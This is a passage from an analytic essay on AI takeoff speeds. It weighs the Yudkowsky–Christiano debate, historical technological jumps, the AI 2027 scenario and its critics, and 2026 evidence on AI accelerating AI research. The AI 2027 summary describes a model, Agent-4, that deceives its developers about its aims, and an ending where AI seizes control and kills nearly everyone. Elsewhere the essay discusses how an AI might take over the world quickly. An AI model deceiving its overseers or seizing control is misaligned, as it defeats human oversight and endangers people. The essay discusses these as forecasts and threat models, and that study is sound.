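Yudkowsky called this "asking for a specific miracle". He also complained that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default and so required proof only for the arguments for a jump.

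That complaint is fair, but a sudden takeoff also requires several assumptions. Some threshold must exist, the AIs just below it must earn little or stay unused, and one project must cross it well before the others. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects that Yudkowsky's account of self-improvement seems to need a world in which AI helps a little with AI research, then improves while adding almost no further help, and then does all of the research. But in many laboratories junior staff do much of the work and still need a brilliant professor for the hardest problems, so it is clearly possible to do two thirds of a research job.

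According to the same summary, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, which is too high to count as a miracle. He put the more extreme version that Yudkowsky imagined at 10 to 20 percent.

### The historical examples

Christiano's favourite precedents were economic growth and technologies that improved steadily, such as computers and chess programs. Yudkowsky preferred cases in which something suddenly started to work.

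| Yudkowsky's example | What he thought it showed | The answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees and humans | A modest change in brain design can add a huge range of abilities | Evolution was not selecting for technology, but AI developers select for usefulness |
| The first nuclear reactor | Behaviour changes completely when each neutron leads to 1.001 more instead of 0.999 | AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it |
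| AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program | A few new ideas can break a trend | A large team had replaced individual programmers |
| AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes | One company can leap far ahead of a whole field | Its economic value was probably small |
| Bitcoin | No earlier currency had most of the ideas and a tenth of the transactions | Bitcoin is small even compared with the AI industry of 2021 |

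They spent the most time on the chimpanzees. Christiano argued that evolution could leave an easy improvement unused for millions of years because it brought no advantage at the time. The Astral Codex Ten blogger compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. Sales shoot up when it opens one, but few companies make that mistake. Yudkowsky replied that evolution's priorities didn't affect his argument. Abilities that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals turned out to be enough for building a nuclear power station, so designs that generalize this far exist, and AI researchers might come across one. This shows that a jump is possible, but not how likely it is.

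AlphaGo is more directly relevant to how competition affects the size of jumps. Christiano expected big jumps on problems few people had worked on and small ones where many had. He thought AI research would attract trillions of dollars and leave few neglected problems. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

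In a later discussion, a critic replied that this depends on how one draws the boundary of a field. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many had worked on balloons and airships. If a small team makes a breakthrough with a new technique, a defender of Christiano's theory could always say that few people had been working on that technique, even though many were working on AI. Christiano answered that a new technique usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in important fields people notice it and invest before it catches up.

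Later events have partly contradicted two of his own examples. He predicted that competitors would reduce the large profit margin of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, and that its shares would lag behind those of other companies exposed to AI. But Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75 percent for the year ending in January 2025, and its shares had risen far more than those of TSMC, the company he compared it with. A company can therefore keep its lead for years in a very valuable market.

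The other example was Codex, OpenAI's programming model, which had just come out. Christiano guessed that its income would start below $10 million a year and then double annually, which would give at most $160 million after four years. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that its programming tool, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release. Programming assistants did improve through several weaker versions, as he expected, but their income grew much faster than he had guessed.

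### How often technologies jump

Anyone can pick examples, so a count is more useful. The research group AI Impacts had made one in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The group looked at 38 measures of technological progress, such as the height of the tallest building and the energy released by a given weight of explosive. For each measure, it extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and calculated how many years early each new record arrived.

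Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new invention now takes it to 800, the gain of 200 units equals a hundred years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counted discontinuities of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred "large". It called a discontinuity "robust" if it judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new record plainly broke it.

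| | All of ten years or more | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 | 16 of 38 | 12 of 38 |
| Share of trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

Ten events produced all 14 of the large, robust discontinuities. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile.

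The 32 percent overstates how often technologies jump, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain a jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a separate estimate of about 4 technologies in 50, or 8 percent, which may also be too high.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that, on average, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of a large, robust discontinuity in any one year, but such discontinuities accounted for about 14 percent of all progress. The yearly figure is suited to estimating whether AI will jump next year. The 14 percent figure, which is well below even odds but too high to dismiss, is a better though rough starting point for estimating whether AI will go from useful to world-changing in a jump.

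In the survey, jumps were much more common in features of products, such as the size of ships, than in other measures (4.6 per trend compared with 0.7). That fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother in the things people care about most. The two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had no discontinuity of ten years or more, but two trends are a very small sample.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic fits Yudkowsky's view. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for sixteen years, but ships held the record for the fastest crossing until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles. In 1919 a converted bomber crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace points out that someone tracking the range of aircraft or missiles could have predicted such jumps. But they would have needed to know what range was required, and nobody knows how capable an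 AI must be to transform the world.

### What a trend assumes

A forecaster who extends a trend in AI seems to be adding no assumptions, but the line depends on several.

One assumption is that investment will keep growing. In an invented example, a test score rises by 10 points each time spending on AI goes up tenfold, and spending starts at $1 million and grows tenfold every two years. The score then rises by 5 points a year. After twelve years spending reaches $1 trillion, and the next 10 points would cost $10 trillion, or about a tenth of what the world produces in a year. Either the score starts rising more slowly soon afterwards, or researchers find a cheaper way to make progress. A sudden rise in spending can also produce a jump without any new idea, which is how Christiano explained AlphaGo.

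The writer Gwern Branwen added that a long trend usually consists of a series of methods, each of which improves slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all. Go programs based on one search method were no longer improving much by the time AlphaGo appeared. Someone can now draw a smooth line from those programs to AlphaGo, but the trend continued only because DeepMind found a new method. Anyone who extends a trend therefore assumes that someone will find the next method in time.

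Forecasters also need a measure whose meaning stays the same as programs improve. Elo ratings, which rank players by their results against each other, work well for human chess and Go. Yudkowsky doubted that they still measure quite the same thing when a few programs far above human level play mostly each other, and Christiano agreed that this was a serious problem.

Whether progress looks like a jump can also depend on the choice of measure and curve. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. It was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a steeper curve that fits the earlier ships better. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. In a discussion of *Observed patterns around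 major technological advancements*, a commenter objects to people who choose a measure and a period that make historical jumps disappear, though people can also choose them to make jumps appear.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the assumed link between a measured score and the abilities people care about. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Gwern answered that no one can work out from a model's perplexity what it can do. OpenAI's researchers might have predicted the score years ahead, but they couldn't have said at what score a model would start to be useful.

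A smooth measure can hide a sudden change. For example, a job might have a hundred steps that must all go right.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the job |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

Someone who measures accuracy on single steps sees a modest improvement. An employer sees an AI that goes from useless to reliable.

Yudkowsky compared arguments from smooth trends to a shell game, because people point to a smooth trend in one quantity and then expect another to be smooth too. Christiano thought this was "totally bogus". He was willing to predict gradual change in the quantities that matter, including the money people pay for AI and the jobs it does, and he invited Yudkowsky to name a better measure. That makes Christiano's view testable. He was also right that someone who rejects every proposed measure can't claim to have been proved correct.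 But forecasts that use only benchmark scores still need separate evidence about what AI can do at each score.

### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find an event in the nearer future that they would predict differently. This was hard because a gradual takeoff and a sudden one may look the same until the jump comes. In November 2021 they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six very difficult problems. Christiano set out the final terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022.

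| Event, for any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest earns a gold medal under its time limits | Under 8% | Over 16% | Yes, in July 2025 |
| An AI built before the contest solves the hardest problem under the same conditions | Under 4% | No figure | No |

Christiano defined the hardest problem as number 6, but number 3 would count instead if number 6 was geometry, or if number 6 was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing "by end of 2025", a slightly looser condition, but the difference turned out not to matter.

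In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the Olympiad's coordinators graded DeepMind's solutions, and that the model worked in ordinary language within the time limit. OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, that its model had no tools or internet access. Both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. Christiano confirmed that the gold medal forecast had come true.

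His forecast about the hardest problem held up, partly because of how "hardest" was defined. DeepMind's programs solved problem 6 in 2024, but the definition counted problem 3 instead, because problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. The programs failed to solve problem 3. They also took two to three days, far over the time limit.

The gold medal favours Yudkowsky, but only slightly. He gave it twice the probability that Christiano did, so anyone who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky's forecasting twice as much as Christiano's, or 67 to 33. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 to 0.84 in Christiano's favour, or about 52 to 48. Christiano noted that even the shift to 67 to 33 may be too large, because neither man had thought very carefully about the contest. The forecasting site Metaculus also put the chance at about 8 percent in late 2021,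 so the result surprised many other people too.

The result is weaker evidence about sudden jumps. Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, since it would suggest that engineering effort matters more than the steady growth of models. But he also wrote that it would hardly test his main argument. His theory allows jumps in fields like machine theorem proving, where there was almost no trend to extend and few people had invested because it had little economic value.

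The IMO results can look smooth or sudden. DeepMind's score rose from 28 in 2024, a silver medal one point short of gold, to 35 in 2025. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any it had solved. But an OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison (2025) wrote that the result relied on recently developed techniques and surprised many people inside the company. Progress that looks gradual on a graph may still be hard to predict, even for people who work on it.

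### Byrnes's new kind of AI

Trends in today's AI would be a poor guide if a different kind of AI replaced it. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain learns, expects such a replacement in *Foom & Doom* (2025). In his scenario, a small group discovers a learning algorithm much closer to the one in the human brain. The algorithm becomes superintelligent without needing to rewrite itself, while the world still looks much like it does today.

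| Required assumption | Byrnes's grounds | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| A much more powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm exists | Human brains learn to do science and engineering without being designed for them | Somebody would have found it by now |
| Large language models don't reach superintelligence first | They depend heavily on imitating people | They are improving quickly and may get there, or may discover the new algorithm |
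| Training needs little computing power | One human brain learns a great deal in one lifetime | Learning also means testing ideas, which can be expensive |
| Little work separates an unimpressive version from a superintelligent one, perhaps 30 person-years or less | Most of the difficulty lies in getting such an algorithm to work at all | New techniques usually start out worse and improve in public view |
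| Nobody else catches up or intervenes in time | There would be no useful early product to warn them | Large demands for equipment would give the project away |

If the fourth assumption is true, Christiano's argument about competition no longer holds, because rivals would have no slightly worse AI to sell.

These assumptions share a cause. If the brain's learning method is simple, training is more likely to be cheap and the last stage of development is more likely to be short. Someone who gave each of the five assumptions a 60 percent chance and treated them as independent would put the chance that all five hold at about 8 percent. If the truth of the first raised the chances of the third and fourth to 90 percent each, that figure would be about 17 percent.

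In a transcript by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger made a point that supports Byrnes. He said that whether there is a human-level algorithm that needs little compute is a fact about the physical world, and he didn't see how the usually modest effect of innovations could settle it. He is right that a base rate can't rule out such an algorithm. But people who can't check directly still need a starting estimate of its probability, and the fact that most innovations have changed little is a reason to start with a low one.

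The computing assumption depends heavily on the estimate of how fast the brain computes. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, a lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations. About 32 good AI chips from 2023 could perform that many in a year, and the project might fit in a basement. At 10^20 operations a second, the estimate that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used at the low end of their range, the same work would take about 3 million chips and be impossible to hide.

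Even the lower figure may leave out some of the resources required. A commenter objected that Byrnes neglects evaluation, the part of learning in which the learner tries things and finds out whether they work. This can use a lot of resources from the start and may be hard to do in secret. Byrnes answered with the example of an AI that spends 24 hours reading about cryptocurrency and experimenting with the code, and then understands it better than any expert. He also described an AI that does the work of all the world's researchers and runs hundreds of thousands of laboratory experiments at once. The commenter replied that people would notice the second AI in advance because of everything it would need to hire.

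The strength of the objection depends on what the AI has to learn. A hundred processors can run a million one-second software tests in under three hours. But a thousand day-long experiments take almost three years if each depends on the one before, however fast the AI thinks. A new algorithm could therefore produce a sudden jump in programming or mathematics while progress in medicine or manufacturing stayed much slower. To take over the world quickly, the AI would need a plan that required few slow experiments, or control of a great deal of existing equipment.

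The reply that language models might discover the new algorithm themselves is stronger now than when Byrnes wrote, because AI does a growing share of AI research. If they did, the break he expects would result from the gradual speed-up that Christiano predicted. The large companies that own those models would also probably learn of the discovery first, which makes it less likely that a small, unnoticed group would develop the algorithm first.

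## AI 2027 and the acceleration of AI research

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might take over the research that improves AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation. His co-authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander.

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI mainly to speed up its own research. In early 2026, a model called Agent-1 helps OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50 percent faster than it would without AI. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and Chinese spies steal it a month later. Agent-3 arrives in March and is a superhuman coder. Lifland described this on the Lawfare podcast as an AI that matches the best human programmer but works much faster and more cheaply. By midyear, research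 runs ten times as fast as it would without AI. In September, Agent-4 surpasses every human AI researcher and makes about a year's progress each week.

OpenBrain's staff then find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them about its aims, and from there the scenario has two endings. In one, the company continues because it fears China, and its AI takes control and kills nearly everyone by about 2030. In the other, the company shuts Agent-4 down and builds a more transparent replacement. People survive, but a small committee holds enormous power.

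### What the scenario requires

The scenario in AI 2027 depends on at least eight assumptions, though it was not written as a list of them. The last column compares each assumption with the evidence available in April 2025.

| Required assumption | Date in the scenario | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies keep building much larger data centres and training runs | Throughout | Continued trend |
| 2. AI completes longer and longer programming tasks, and each doubling of length comes sooner than the last | To March 2027 | Faster trend |
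| 3. AI's help makes AI research several times faster | From early 2026 | New event |
| 4. Better methods let models reason, remember and learn in new ways | Early 2027 | New event |
| 5. AI becomes better than the best people at choosing which ideas to test | September 2027 | New event |
| 6. Research keeps accelerating although the supply of chips does not | Late 2027 | New event |
| 7. The leading AI has aims its developers did not intend | Late 2027 | New event |
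| 8. Governments let AI run factories, robots and weapons soon after it appears | From 2028 | New event |

The first six assumptions lead to superintelligence, and the other two lead to the worse ending. The second, third and fifth share a cause, since an AI that can manage a month-long project is probably also speeding up research and learning what makes a good experiment. Treating them as independent would make the scenario look less likely than it is.

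In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, but he accepts that vaguer statements are more likely to be true.

### Task length and research speed-up

The second assumption concerns a quantity that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calls the time horizon. As IEEE Spectrum explains, METR records how long people take over a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. The researchers fit a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

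P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks. The horizon measures how long the work would take a person, so an AI with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes. In early 2025 METR found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months.

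The third assumption concerns the progress multiplier, which compares the pace of algorithmic progress with and without AI's help. If OpenBrain makes ten months' worth of improvements in one month, the multiplier is 10. Overall progress speeds up by less, because it also depends on chips. If a share s of progress normally comes from better algorithms and the supply of chips does not speed up, then

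overall speed-up = (1 − s) + s × m

where m is the multiplier. With s at one half, a multiplier of 3 makes overall progress twice as fast, and a multiplier of 10 makes it 5.5 times as fast. A third figure, how much faster the researchers themselves work, is usually higher than either. People often quote one of these numbers as if it were another, although a twofold gain means something quite different in each case.

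### titotal's critique

The authors backed up their dates with a statistical model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, attacked the curves in that model. The main target was a "superexponential" curve, to which the authors gave a little under half of the weight. On this curve each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, infinitely many doublings take

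T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

So the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date, and the starting point hardly affects when the AI reaches any given level. In this invented example, the first doubling takes five months, and the target is a task that takes a person one working month (167 hours).

| Time horizon today | Months to target, steady doubling | Months to target, each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
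| 15 minutes | 47 | 31 |
| 15 seconds | 76 | 40 |
| 15 milliseconds | 126 | 47 |

In the model, an AI with a horizon 60,000 times shorter reaches the target only sixteen months later. The result therefore comes mostly from the model's assumptions and depends very little on how good AI is today. titotal also showed that a graph the forecasters had used to publicise the forecast did not show a curve from the model, and argued that nobody should base decisions on a model that lacks both a strong theoretical justification and a record of fitting the data.

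AI 2027 argues that later doublings may be easier than early ones, because someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. It also argues that an AI that could do everything people do would have no finite horizon. These are reasons to expect some upward bend, but they do not establish the figure of 10 percent.

Lifland had checked titotal's draft for errors. An update he released that June addressed some of the objections, though titotal thought most of them still stood. Lifland accepted that the model was imperfect but considered it the least bad one available. He also defended publishing it, because readers could see where the dates came from and criticise them.

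The team built a new model in December 2025, and by August 2026 the team was conceding much of the point. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list "huge weaknesses" in forecasts from time horizons: nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, and people disagree sharply about how much the curve should bend. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's central figures were a twofold speed-up in August 2026, a twentyfold speed-up when AI could replace a company's programmers, and a doubling of the *gain* (the speed-up minus 1) every five months. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AI would reach that level in May 2028. If the speed-up in August was only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030. This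 method is an improvement because it depends on how useful AI is now, but the starting figure came partly from surveys of AI companies' own staff.

### The year in the title

The authors have said that 2027 was nearer to the single most likely year, though many readers took it for their median forecast, the date with even odds of being too early or too late. It was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, according to Lifland's AXRP interview. By publication the authors' medians were later, and the subtitle of Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* was "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The most likely year can easily be earlier than the median. If someone gives superhuman AI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 45 percent later or never, the most likely year is 2027 but the median falls in 2029.

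Their forecasts have since moved a long way in both directions.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (scenario) | Superhuman coder | March 2027 |
| December 2025 (new model) | Automated coder | May 2031 |
| April 2026 (Kokotajlo) | Automated coder | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 (Kokotajlo, Halstead, Lifland) | Automated coder | November 2027, January 2029, January 2030 |
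| November 2026 (all authors of the update) | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably some time in 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher, which is a harder milestone, is an AI that the company would rather keep than all its human researchers. The December figures come from Isshiki's (一色) *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, which attributes the delay to limits on electricity, data centres and chips in the new model. The April figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

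In the latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a median that moves by years within months is a poor guide to the date, and the range deserves more attention. In August, Lifland's middle 80 percent for the arrival of the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

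### Thorstad's objections

The sixth assumption, that research can go on accelerating itself, has its own literature. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion needs growth to speed up and stay fast until machines far exceed people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that requires a great deal of evidence, and gives four further reasons to doubt it:

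- **Ideas get harder to find.** Researchers make the easy discoveries first.
- **Bottlenecks.** Speeding up one part of a process helps little once another part limits the whole.
- **Physical limits.** Chips, energy and factories cannot grow without end.
- **Diminishing returns to hardware.** Computing power has grown exponentially while performance in areas such as chess has risen roughly in a straight line.

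Thorstad then examines the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom's defences of the intelligence explosion, and finds that both assume the strong growth they need to establish.

His best-known evidence for the first reason is a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* found that Moore's law now needs more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Hanson had asked for figures like these in 1998. They support Thorstad's premise, but they support his conclusion less clearly. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the period, so each doubling took only about 15 percent more effort than the last (1.15²¹ is about 19). In Hanson's 1998 argument, progress slows only if each doubling needs more than twice the effort of the one before. The increase in difficulty was therefore far too small to stop an explosion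 if faster chips had supplied all the research effort. But chip research also needs people, experiments and factories, which makes the bottleneck objection more serious than the first.

### The threshold for a software explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought tried to measure the same thing for software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine that AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who then look for the next improvement. Let r be the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. (Yudkowsky's r in 1998 was a different quantity.) Each doubling of software then takes

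2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though the researchers are multiplying.

In a later Forethought paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings take the following times.

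| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 283% | About 6,000 years |
| 0.8 | 119% | 8 years |
| 1.0 | 100% | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | 25 months |
| 3.6 | 61% | 10 months |

The median estimate gives a curve close to the one titotal criticised, on which each doubling takes 90 percent as long as the last. This curve, however, is based on an estimate of research returns and describes efficiency, not task length. The estimate is extremely uncertain, and research returns (r) would probably fall as software approached the best that its chips could run. Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60 percent chance that fully automated research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

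The calculation is very sensitive to bottlenecks. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many they can run. If labour and computing power matter equally, four times the labour only doubles the total effort, and r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. An estimate of 1.2 that ignored computing power would fall well short.

### AI as normal technology

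Two weeks after *AI 2027*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the main rival account, *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish inventing new methods from developing products, and both from diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for about forty years, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it. Regulation and the need for reliability slow adoption further in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous.

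They also doubt that greater intelligence would bring power by itself. They think people can keep control through ordinary means, such as audits, access limits and fail-safes, and that supervising AI will make up a growing share of human work.

This is a strong objection to the eighth assumption, and it extends Max More's forecast of "a Surge, not a Singularity". It is much weaker against the third, because AI companies write their own software, can adopt a new model the day they finish training it, and need no regulator's approval to use it in research. Narayanan and Kapoor need separate reasons to expect slow progress inside the companies, and they offer some, including the cost of experiments and the need to learn from real-world use. In a joint article in *Asterisk* magazine in November 2025, the two camps agreed that AI would stay a normal technology until someone built a very capable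 form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if it came soon. Much of their dispute is therefore about whether AI research is about to accelerate.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until 2026 there was little evidence that AI sped up any kind of software work. In February METR (2026) reported on trials in which developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. It judged that these figures were probably too low, because the keenest users of AI were largely missing from the trials. On the AI Futures Project's own scorecard, quoted in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, overall progress was 65 percent of the scenario's pace, but the speed-up of research was only 17 percent of the predicted value. By August the team put overall progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

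METR then sent staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models had improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. On the main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

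Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and was 1.4 when every developer's models were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Taking 80 percent of the extra 0.9 gives an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7, which the AI Futures Project calculated was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

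Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, calculates what a doubling of overall progress would require in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Computing power contributes part of the progress, so algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, though Cotra allows for 2 to 3. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers must be working at the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times their old speed. Ideas are also getting used up faster, which raises the present figure to around 10. This is close to the figure from Anthropic's staff, who had reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model.

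The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the answer depends heavily on the overall figure. If overall progress were 1.4 times as fast and half of it normally came from algorithms, the algorithms would be improving 1.8 times as fast and the researchers working about 3 times as fast. Self-reports can also be too high. METR (2026) had earlier estimated that if researchers spend half their time coding and AI raises their output of code eightfold, they work about 2.8 times as fast (the square root of 8). If AI's code is twice as long for the same work, the figure drops to 2. Cotra's reasoning also contains a tension, because the equal weighting that makes the researchers' speed-up so large also raises the threshold for an explosion on fixed chips from 1 to 2.

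Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the evidence would give others a roadmap for going faster. He agreed with many of the report's conclusions and noted METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". METR took no payment for the work but depends on companies for access.

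The finding surprised even the AI Futures Project, whose most aggressive model in August had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4 percent. On the team's own figures, this was a miracle. Someone who trusted that model could reasonably have doubted the measurement. Suppose, with invented figures, that METR would report such a speed-up 70 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not. Starting from 4 percent, the chance that it is real rises only to about 23 percent. The team decided that the model was wrong, which is defensible given the other signs of acceleration. But one of its new forecasts keeps only the old model's rare runs that match METR's estimate, and in those a superhuman AI researcher arrives by February 2027. The simpler extrapolations rely less on the model that had just failed, and they range from July 2027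 to mid-2028.

Other forecasters changed their forecasts less or were more worried. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that there was a reasonable chance that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government within six months.

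### OpenAI's loss curve

Later in November, OpenAI published a second piece of evidence, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the pretraining loss of its models, meaning how badly they predict unseen text before any further training. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

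AI's own research may have contributed little to this striking break in the trend. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a reader of the forum LessWrong, gives a similar account, in which OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. The earlier figures fit this account. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Fitting a line through that stall makes the recovery look steeper. If gw is right, part of the acceleration is a one-off, and a forecaster who extends the new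 line is assuming another backlog of unused research.

Broader measures don't show the same jump. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output, which could explain why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two capability indexes stayed on theirs.

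### Research tasks and research taste

OpenAI and Google have also released data on how their own staff use AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that these data refute the forecasts. He writes that real work is messier than benchmarks, and that the length of task OpenAI's agents can handle with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied.

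The horizon is much shorter under a stricter standard of reliability. In the formula above, with b equal to 1, the tasks a model completes 80 percent of the time are a quarter as long as those it completes half the time. But if b stays the same, a stricter standard doesn't make the horizon grow more slowly, so it can't explain the slow growth that Naam reports. However, four months is a short time over which to measure a trend.

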